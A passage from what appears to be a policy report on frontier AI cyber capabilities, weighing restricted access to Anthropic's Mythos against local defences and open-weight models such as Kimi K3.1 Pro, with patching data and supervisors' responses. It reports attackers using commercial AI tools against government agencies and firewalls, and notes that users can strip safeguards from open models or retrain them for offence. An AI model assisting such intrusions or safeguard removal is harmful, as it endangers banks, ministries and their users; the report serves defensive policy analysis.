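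One reply is that the United States already does what it fears others will do. According to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. This shows a double standard, but a second attacker would be no less dangerous than the first.

The risk of misuse depends on what a government receives. News of a model's abilities gives it no weapon, and a service that returns only flaws in the customer's own code gives it very little it could use as one. If an agency uses the model directly, the developer can restrict that use to systems the agency is responsible for, monitor it and cut off access. These controls are imperfect, so the risk of misuse remains a strong reason to refuse any country's intelligence service unrestricted access.

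The South also has no single interest that a representative could defend. Cai and Guan sort its governments into four types by capability and priorities. Most African Union members put development first, and Southeast Asian states balance outside rules against their own needs. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek autonomy, while Pacific and Caribbean states work mainly through international and regional bodies. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on issues such as affordable computing, and warn against "Southern romanticism", which overlooks these differences. India's conduct supports their warning. It negotiated for its own organisations and joined a group directed against China, and there is no sign that its neighbours gained anything.

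Each exposed state can claim a right to warning for itself, even when Southern states' interests are divided. Kenya's case depends on the risk to Kenyan banks, whatever India wants. Divided interests are a serious problem for a vote on thresholds, because a seat for "the South" would do little for Fiji if India or Brazil filled it.

Even a state with its own seat needs a position to put forward. India has struggled to settle its position despite having a large software industry. By October, after Krishnan's remarks in June, Vaishnaw was saying that India was moving towards regulation, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. He promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments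 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A government with a handful of specialists would find it even harder to settle a position, and would probably end up relying on developers' numbers when it voted.

But a threshold is only partly a technical matter. It depends on how often a model completes an attack, which evaluators can estimate, but also on questions they can't answer, such as how many days a country can manage without mobile payments or whether its hospitals should get help before its banks. A health or finance ministry can answer these without a test laboratory, as long as it can trust somebody else's measurements. Having technical staff doesn't guarantee a hearing, as the UK institute's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 showed.

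## The case for building local defences and using open models

India needed about seven months to get a restricted model to one of its agencies, and on the evening of 12 June the US government cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. A smaller state could reasonably decide to work on something other than getting access to such models. Supporters of this view recommend ordinary cyber defence, which helps whatever model an attacker uses, and open-weight models, which no foreign government can take back once somebody has downloaded them. A ministry can do either without the other, and with a small budget it may have to choose.

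### Institutions and basic defence first

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricting a model works only briefly, because other developers catch up. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. On that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Work with more lasting benefits, such as speeding up repairs and spotting intruders by their behaviour, competes with access restrictions for money and attention. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the main US civilian cyber defence agency, by $700 million for 2027.

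The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It was writing for American policymakers, who can change the restrictions. Nepal and Ghana can control only how well prepared they are when the next model arrives, so the argument applies to them more strongly.

Most of the work of building local defences is routine. With an inventory, a ministry can identify which of its computers run the software named in a warning. Patching fixes flaws that others have already found. Offline backups let a hospital restore its records after a ransomware attack, even if nobody knows how the attackers got in. An incident team gives foreign developers someone to contact, and trained supervisors can check whether banks have taken these measures.

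These measures also determine how useful a restricted model would be. Mythos would give a ministry a longer list of flaws in its systems. If the staff can't repair the flaws they already know about, the longer list won't protect anyone, and it would help any attacker who stole it.

Officials can practise responding to AI-enabled attacks without access to a frontier model. iAfrica's *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* describes a Kenyan exercise in which government, regulators, infrastructure operators and companies had to make decisions together during simulated AI-enabled attacks and ransomware incidents.

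Local capacity can still leave a country dependent on foreign companies if those companies help build it. Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University has studied digital sovereignty in Kenya, the state's attempt to control its data, infrastructure and technology. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he finds that training in AI and cybersecurity often brings foreign technology firms into public institutions, fits education to foreign demand and prepares workers for lower-paid jobs in the industry. He uses the term "skills fix" for the belief that training alone will end dependence. His later article, *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), discusses institutional capacity and access to frontier AI.

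Moloto describes research that supports Jili's concern. Five foreign companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Huawei, control 80–90% of cloud infrastructure in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and governments ask such companies to train officials in how to regulate AI. Spending a training budget on ten permanent, decently paid posts in a national incident team would probably do more for a country's defence than spending it on a vendor's course for ten thousand people.

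Other critics reject self-sufficiency as a goal. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* treats sovereignty as bargaining power, and points out that storing data at home achieves little if foreign firms control the systems that process it. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* recommends that governments know what they rely on, why, and what they will do if it fails. By this standard, a central bank that doesn't know what it would do if Mythos failed shouldn't build its defences around the model.

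Training a national model is the most expensive way for a country to seek independence in AI. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* notes that the loudest advocate of this approach is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) says that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, but that they can still adopt AI by improving governance. These objections are much weaker against downloading an open model that somebody else has already paid to train.

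### What open models can do in cyber tests

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). But the UK institute and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

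On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April with the same token limit, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5 by the time of the K3 test. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran arbitrary code inside Chrome's V8 engine, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the test's 41 flaws.

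The security testing company Irregular ran K3 on its own computers, as a national team would. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 had no verified success on a harder set, in which models must find new flaws in real targets.

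Moonshot published the weights of a much stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that further training had also made the model better at finding flaws, so the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It then tested the filtered model and a similar unfiltered one on recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and two widely used pieces of JavaScript software. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered one 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

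The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release was consistent with that aim, since another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

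The table shows the cyber results Moonshot published, as percentages, taken from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* and kv.by. A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
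| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

The American models in the table had an active fallback that can pass blocked requests to a weaker model, so their full ability may be higher than the table shows.

Mythos Preview, the model that started the alarm, had an ExploitGym result in April that works out at 17.5%. K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Moonshot may have used different settings, but it suggests that anyone can now download a model about as good at this task as the one Anthropic withheld seven months earlier. This fits Lambert's estimate.

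Independent tests also show a large improvement. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Cyber Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 41% for K3. On another of the firm's security tests, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, compared with 93% for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The firm ran these tests before Moonshot published the weights.

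American and European open models have been weaker at this work. In June, the UK institute and CAISI named the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and K3 then overtook it. A government that rules out Chinese models for political reasons, or because an ally objects, must therefore accept a weaker one.

An open model is most useful for software that nobody with access to Mythos will ever examine, such as a ministry's locally written tax portal. Moonshot makes a similar point about older systems that get little attention. The ministry could run the model on its own premises to scan the portal's code, which would avoid the problem that made India's CERT-In hesitate to use Mythos on sensitive data.

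### What a small national team would need

Downloading K3.1 Pro is much easier than running it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even its compressed weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, which describes the earlier model of the same size, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so one server can hold the model and have enough memory left to run it.

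One server would be enough for a few analysts but not for a service used by every bank in the country. According to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends 64 or more such chips, which would mean at least eight servers.

As an illustration, suppose a server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, electricity and cooling cost $30,000 a year, and each employee costs $40,000 a year. The team has two engineers to run the server, three analysts to check the flaws the model reports and help system owners fix them, and a head who decides what to scan.

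| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One server, spread over four years | $125,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | $30,000 |
| Six staff | $240,000 |
| Total | $395,000 |

Staff account for about three-fifths of the total. If a country of ten million people spent as much per person on cybersecurity as India, it would have a budget of $10 million a year, and the team would take about 4% of it. Eight servers would cost $4 million to buy, or 40% of one year's budget. Salaries could be much higher, since people with these skills can work for foreign companies.

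The team could also pay to use the model on Moonshot's servers, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $30, compared with $120 for Mythos 5.2. The team's own server would be cheaper only if it ran more than 5,000 such jobs a year, or about 14 a day. For most small teams, the reason to buy a server is therefore confidentiality and control, not price. A cautious team could use the hosted service for public code and its own server for everything else.

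K3's licence is unlikely to be a problem for an incident team. It requires a separate agreement only from businesses that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million, and it requires branding from very large commercial users, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

Before connecting an agent to real systems, the team also has to decide who is responsible for it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as summarised by TechInformed, recommends deciding who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Six people can share those duties, but an agency with one overworked specialist can't do them properly. Such an agency would do better to spend its first $395,000 on an inventory, backups and staff.

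### Attackers with the same weights

Anyone who wants to attack the tax portal can download K3.1 Pro too. The UK institute and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and users can remove the safeguards from any open model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the UK institute as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An attacker with enough money could also retrain K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

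Attackers can use open models too. That is a good argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it gives defenders little reason to avoid weights that are already public. If Kenya's incident team refused to run K3.1 Pro, attackers would still have it. A government that campaigns for more open releases does have to answer the objection, because it would be asking developers to make new models available to attackers as well as defenders. It could reply that its defenders would otherwise have nothing comparable, while well-funded attackers might steal or build a model anyway. That reply is more convincing for countries that can't get into a trusted access programme.

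Moonshot's filter also hinders defenders, because a model that has learned less about attacks will miss some flaws they want to find.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Running an open model doesn't end a country's dependence on foreign companies. A Nigerian agency that rents a server from Amazon or Huawei can still lose access to it. But the agency keeps the model's weights and can move them to another machine, which a customer of Mythos can't do. Buying a server gives more protection, although US export controls could later stop the agency from replacing its Nvidia chips.

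Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, according to ITWeb's *Data sovereignty without infrastructure sovereignty is legal fiction*. This shortage is a serious obstacle to training large models or serving millions of users, but it matters less for local defences that use open models. A single server uses roughly as much power as a few busy restaurant kitchens. Reliable electricity is likely to be a harder problem than data centre capacity.

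The supply of new models is less secure than the copies already downloaded. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and of distilling Anthropic's Fable (training K3 on the stronger model's answers). If they are right, tighter US controls could delay later Chinese models. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese firms trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with US rules. Those models are much older and smaller than K3, so they are weak evidence that Moonshot could do without better chips.

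China could also restrict supply. In October it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. The draft could cover strong open models, depending on how officials define these tools. The supply of American open models also depends on politics. In July, about 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter urging Washington not to heavily restrict downloadable models.

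A copy of a model soon falls behind newer ones. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, and its successor solved four-fifths about three months later. A team that could no longer get new models would soon be checking its systems with a much weaker model than its attackers had.

### Whether basic defence is fast enough

Automated attacks are the hardest problem for the institutions-first view. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to build an attack. If an attacker could build one from a newly published patch in the same time, a ministry that took 30 days to install the patch would leave its computers open to attack for almost the whole month. Installing patches within three days would remove about 90% of that exposure, and doing so depends more on staff and planning than on a frontier model.

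Patching cannot fix a zero-day vulnerability, because no patch exists yet. Separating networks can still limit how far an intruder gets, and offline backups can still be used to restore data afterwards. Current tests probably overstate how easily models defeat such measures, since the UK institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. But a team that reads its alerts the next morning will discover a two-hour attack only after it has ended. Such a team needs automatic monitoring, which is another possible use for a locally run model.

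Building institutions also takes much longer than building models. Ghana's reforms took nine years, while Lambert estimates that defenders have less than one. A country starting now should therefore begin with work it can finish in months, such as listing its most important systems, testing their backups and naming a contact for warnings. It should recruit its incident team at the same time.

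## Whether access to a restricted model makes a country safer

Supporters of restriction, wider access and local defences disagree partly about the factual question of whether access to Mythos makes a country safer. Every country can install the fixes made with Mythos, so access makes a country safer only if it adds protection beyond those fixes. How much it adds depends on how quickly fixes reach the country's computers and how much of its software nobody abroad checks.

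### From discovery to installation

One flaw that Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic reported in May that an attacker could have used the flaw to forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

A suspected flaw of this kind usually goes first to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Anthropic normally keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. Up to this point a poorer country gains time, because others have done work that its own agencies might not manage. When the maintainers release the fix, a bank in Lusaka can download it on the same day as a bank in London.

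The poorer country starts to lose time after the fix is released, because somebody has to notice it and tell the people who run the software. In South Korea, the security company AhnLab did this for local users. Its *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* lists the affected products, including wolfSSL and the web server NGINX. Where no company or national response team does this, each administrator has to follow dozens of projects alone.

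Fixes to wolfSSL are delayed further because the library is often built into other products. A router's manufacturer, for example, has to include the repaired library in its own update before the owner can install it, and an old router may no longer get updates.

Attackers also hear about flaws sooner after a fix than they used to. *X.js* (2026) examines security notices for software that runs on Node.js, a common system for web servers. Up to 2018, the median notice appeared 162 days after the patch. The gap was 64 days in 2021 and has been one to five days since 2023. With a gap of 162 days, an office that installed updates every three months would usually have installed the patch before the notice came out. The same office may now run the flawed version for most of three months after attackers have read about it.

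### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. The network company Cloudflare found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic's public count of fixes doesn't include the partners' own products, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws still exist.

The count covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which it last updated on 2 November. The two columns below can't show a trend, because the May figures cover only serious flaws and the November figures cover flaws of any severity.

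| Stage | 22 May, high or critical only | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The other 4,458 have no known fix that any country could install. Some of those reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without outside review. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, had assessed 34 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

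Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 new ones since September. Anthropic reports a total of 629, so the ledger evidently misses many fixes. Even 629 is small compared with the 37,966 suspected flaws.

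Garrity also found that about 1,650 entries in the ledger are marked as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so Garrity is probably wrong to think that other people had found and fixed these flaws first. On that definition, the duplicates show that Anthropic had trouble sorting its results.

Garrity credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws, of which attackers are known to have exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the flaws may have been fixed in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in, so the low count does little to show whether Glasswing prevented attacks.

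The partners' success also makes more work for everyone who installs updates. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing. A ministry with two administrators gets the same updates as a large bank.

### How long the head start has to be

Suppose a maintainer releases a fix and attackers begin to exploit the flaw 30 days later. If a country's administrators patch half of the remaining machines every 15 days, 25% are still exposed when the attacks begin. If they take 60 days to patch half, about 71% are still exposed. In general, the exposed share is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *t* is the number of days since the fix and *h* is the number of days administrators take to patch half of the remaining machines.

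| Days from fix to first attacks | Half patched every 15 days | Half patched every 18.5 days (2025 data) | Half patched every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 57% | 84% |
| 30 | 25% | 32% | 71% |
| 60 | 6% | 11% | 50% |
| 90 | 2% | 3% | 35% |
| 180 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 13% |

The slower country needs 120 days to reach the 25% that the faster one reaches in 30. The gap between them is zero on the day of the fix, peaks at 47 percentage points on day 40, and then shrinks, so a short head start can widen the gap while making both countries safer. A government that can't patch quickly therefore has a good reason to ask for a long head start.

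The time administrators take to install a fix is counted from the fix's release, not from the day a developer decides to withhold a model. If reviewers and maintainers use 60 days of a 90-day restriction, administrators have only 30 left to install the fix.

The third column uses measured data from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys. Each record covers one flaw on one system, and the flaws all appear in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US agency CISA. In 2025, 35% of these records were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. If patching followed the halving rule, those shares would mean that organisations patched half of the remaining flaws every 18.5 days in 2025 and every 15 days in 2024.

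The faster rate in the example is therefore realistic for Qualys's customers, but the rule's figures for later dates are too low. About 9% of the cases stayed open with no prospect of a fix soon, so the true figures for 90 and 180 days would be closer to 10% than to zero.

A more serious problem for the head-start argument is that a head start protects people who install updates before any attack has been reported, and most organisations in these data did not. CISA lists a flaw only once attackers are exploiting it, and organisations had patched just 12% of the cases before the listing, although some of these flaws may not have had a fix by then.

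Other measurements are worse. Verizon's annual breach report, which used data on more than 13,000 organisations, found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in the use of AI to find flaws, so the longer delays had other causes.

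None of these sources breaks its results down by country, so the 60-day rate remains an assumption, though it has some indirect support. In 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for insecure systems, identified more than 6,000 well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa, many of them in outdated routers and remote-access systems, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*. But INTERPOL gives no comparable number for Europe or North America, where late patching is also common.

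Access to Mythos would not by itself change how fast a country installs updates to Windows or wolfSSL. If the slower country patched half of its remaining machines every 30 days instead of every 60, the share still unpatched on day 30 would fall from 71% to 50%. Doubling the head start to 60 days would reduce exposure by the same amount. A government can hire administrators without permission from Anthropic or the US government, so faster patching is the better use of its effort for imported software.

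Access could still help with flaws that have no fix yet. An agency that ran its own scan of wolfSSL might find the same weakness and isolate the machines that depend on it while the maintainers worked on a patch. The agency would need skilled staff and would have to keep the flaw secret.

### Software that nobody abroad scans

The case for access is much stronger for software that only one country uses. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed software only where the company is authorised to examine it. A national identity register, a tax system or a small bank's accounting program therefore gets no outside scan unless its owner arranges one, and if nobody looks for its flaws, they will not be patched, however long the head start.

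Some widely shared software matters most to poorer countries, such as DHIS2, an open-source system that many of their health ministries use to manage data. Anthropic has disclosed a serious flaw in DHIS2 that could let an attacker send unauthorised commands to the database. The ministries benefited from a scan they did not have to run, although each still has to update its own server. Since October, maintainers of open-source projects have been able to request scans from Anthropic. A government that builds a public service on open code may therefore get outside help that it would not get with a closed system, but attackers can also read the code.

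The IMF considers closed, industry-specific financial software harder to target for now than open-source infrastructure. That gives local systems some protection, but attackers can still break into them. For example, Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit, the security company that investigated the attack, reported the theft of 195 million identity and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes companies, dead people or duplicates. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the attackers exploited at least 20 flaws and that their targets included the federal tax authority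 and the electoral institute.

Restricting Mythos would not have prevented the attack, which was over before Anthropic announced the model and relied on products that anyone could buy. Whether a scan would have helped depends on how many of the 20 flaws were in the agencies' own code and how many in ordinary products they had failed to update. The published accounts don't make this clear.

A government may not need a restricted model to scan its local systems. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security scanner, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic didn't say how serious they were. Maintainers of open-source projects have fixed only 629 of the flaws reported to them since November 2025. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend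 on volunteers. A tax authority that controls its own software could fix it just as directly if it still employs people who understand the code or can pay the contractor who wrote it.

How much a restricted model adds is harder to judge. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But experts have been examining Firefox for two decades, and most of its easy flaws are gone. A tax portal that nobody has tested probably has many flaws that a weaker model would find. Its owner would gain more from a first scan by any capable model than from moving up to Mythos afterwards.

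### Whether attacks fall harder on developing countries

The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published a month after the announcement of Mythos, argues that models can find and exploit flaws faster than organisations can patch them. Because banks share software, cloud providers and payment networks, one flaw could disrupt many banks at once. Poorer countries have less money for defence, so attackers who look for weak targets may choose them more often.

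In a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones spreading quickly and widely through shared technology. They recommend controls that contain a breach, which a country can put in place without a frontier model.

Each step of the IMF's argument is plausible, and the World Bank's finding that risky financial sectors and weak cyber defences often occur together supports the premise about poorer countries. But the argument is a prediction: the IMF wrote that these countries "may be" disproportionately exposed, and its May article gives no attack rates for rich and poor countries. The OECD makes a similar prediction about emerging Asian markets, where digital finance is growing quickly and small firms make up over 99% of businesses. But its most striking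 figure is for the rich G7 economies, where cyber incidents at small and medium-sized firms rose more than fourteenfold between early 2021 and early 2025.

Amazon has published the best evidence that attackers pick weak targets. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign that compromised more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker had limited skills and used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools. When a system was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. Amazon saw concentrations of victims in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Southeast Asia and Northern Europe.

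Five of those six regions consist mostly of developing countries, which fits the IMF's prediction. However, Amazon did not report how many victims each region had or how many of these firewalls were in use there. If South Asia has many more of them than Northern Europe, a random attack would hit South Asia more often. The attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, not new flaws. A second login check would have stopped most of these break-ins, and Mythos would have added little.

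INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. The figure comes from a survey in which INTERPOL asked authorities in 36 countries how often their cases involved AI. "Occasionally" was the answer from 47% and "frequently" from 8%, which correspond to 17 and 3 of the 36 countries. The 55% therefore most likely means that 20 countries see AI in at least some of their cases, and it is almost certainly not a share of crimes. The survey also describes 2025, before Mythos, and there is no matching survey from a richer region.

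In Africa, too, recorded attacks depend on more than weak defences. South Africa accounted for 92% of the ransomware detections that the security company TrendAI recorded on the continent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *INTERPOL flags AI as the new engine of African cybercrime* (2026). It has one of Africa's most digitised economies, so it offers criminals more to steal and probably has more of the security products that detect attacks. Poorer neighbours may suffer fewer attacks or just notice fewer of them.

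Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes cases from Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). Anthropic's report covers surveillance and influence campaigns as well as hacking. The cases show that people misuse AI in or against some of the world's poorest countries, but they don't show how often, because the company selected them.

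The evidence so far shows that AI-assisted attacks reach developing countries and that attackers favour weak targets. Nobody has yet shown that such attacks harm developing countries disproportionately, or that access to a restricted model reduces the harm.

### Observations that would settle the question

Researchers could start by measuring how quickly countries install patches. They could pick a few flaws that Mythos found in software visible from the internet and count the servers in each country still running the old version each week. If Kenya and Germany patched at similar rates, the main worry about a head start would disappear, but if Kenya took four times as long, the 60-day column in the table would be roughly accurate. Governments could also collect the data themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how long a critical patch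 takes to reach every affected machine, and a central bank could require its banks to report this.

Comparing countries requires a rate, such as successful AI-assisted attacks per 10,000 exposed systems. Researchers could compare this rate before and after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026, since attackers everywhere got the model at the same time. A larger rise in developing countries than elsewhere, after allowing for differences in reporting, would support the IMF's prediction.

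Investigators should also record how each attacker got in. If most successful attacks on poorer countries use weak passwords and old flaws, access to Mythos will prevent few of them. The case for access would be much stronger if a growing share of attacks exploited unknown flaws in local software.

The most direct test would compare similar organisations with and without a restricted model. India's CERT-In could scan one group of government systems with Mythos, scan a second with a public or open model, and leave a third to its usual checks for six months before scanning it too. It would count the serious flaws repaired in each group and any later break-ins. If the first two groups did equally well, a government could stop lobbying for Mythos and spend the money on repairs.

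## Whether the states that test models also set the cyber rules

A state that gains little protection from testing frontier models may still want the influence that testing could bring. In theory, a testing institute would use its results to define a danger, and officials would set a capability threshold based on it. Developers would then adopt the threshold in their policies, supervisors would write it into guidance for banks and power companies, and governments that can't run tests would copy the guidance. If every step worked, a few institutes in London and Washington would in effect write the cyber rules for countries such as Ghana and Peru.

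Only parts of this happened in 2026. Warnings about Mythos spread quickly, and supervisors in many countries responded by telling banks how to protect themselves, but they set no limits on models.

### How financial supervisors learned of the danger

The first warnings came from Anthropic and from officials who had spoken to it. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five large American banks within a day of the announcement on 7 April. A week later Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

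Singapore's central bank issued an advisory on 17 April that named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as its triggers, according to SAPinsider, a trade publication for users of SAP software. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber only three days earlier, too recently for anyone to have evaluated it thoroughly, so the advisory probably relied on what the developers had said about their models.

South Africa's regulators were better connected than most. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where the governor of the Reserve Bank and the head of the national treasury represent South Africa. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups. Roughly half of the UN's 193 member states are therefore neither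 represented on the FSB nor regularly consulted by it.

Ten days before news of the briefing, Fundi Tshazibana, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said in a speech that nobody had independently verified all of Anthropic's claims. The UK institute's April evaluation could not verify them all because it used simulated targets. In the speech, *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector* (Tshazibana, 2026), she called the FSB's list of AI risks the best map available. She also said that supervisors were short of AI specialists and that she expected South Africa to have its own regulatory arrangements by early 2027.

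In Nigeria, too, a developer supplied the evidence. *Cyber Threats* (Komolafe, 2026) reports that the central bank's chief risk officer, Blaise Ijebor, cited an Anthropic investigation of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the operation. That figure is AI's share of the work in one attack, so a Nigerian bank can't use it to judge how many of the attacks it faces involve AI.

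Test results can also change meaning as people repeat them. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the UK institute's simulated attack, and all 32 in some attempts, but Rodríguez Fernández writes that it solved 22. He also argues that frontier AI has crossed a capability threshold, citing Mythos's score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%, and both scores come from Anthropic. They show a large improvement, but an improvement crosses a threshold only if somebody has decided where the threshold lies and what should follow, and no financial supervisor had done so.

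### What the supervisors ordered

The table shows some of the measures that followed. SAPinsider describes those in Asia and Australia, Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) those of the European Central Bank (ECB), and The Rio Times' *Ghana Orders Banks to Block Suspect Payments* (2026) those in Ghana.

| Place | Authority | Date in 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
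| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | 15 April | Lists of AI systems in use, access controls, tests for abuse, human oversight of transaction decisions |
| Australia | Securities and Investments Commission | 8 May | Boards and risk committees must discuss its open letter |
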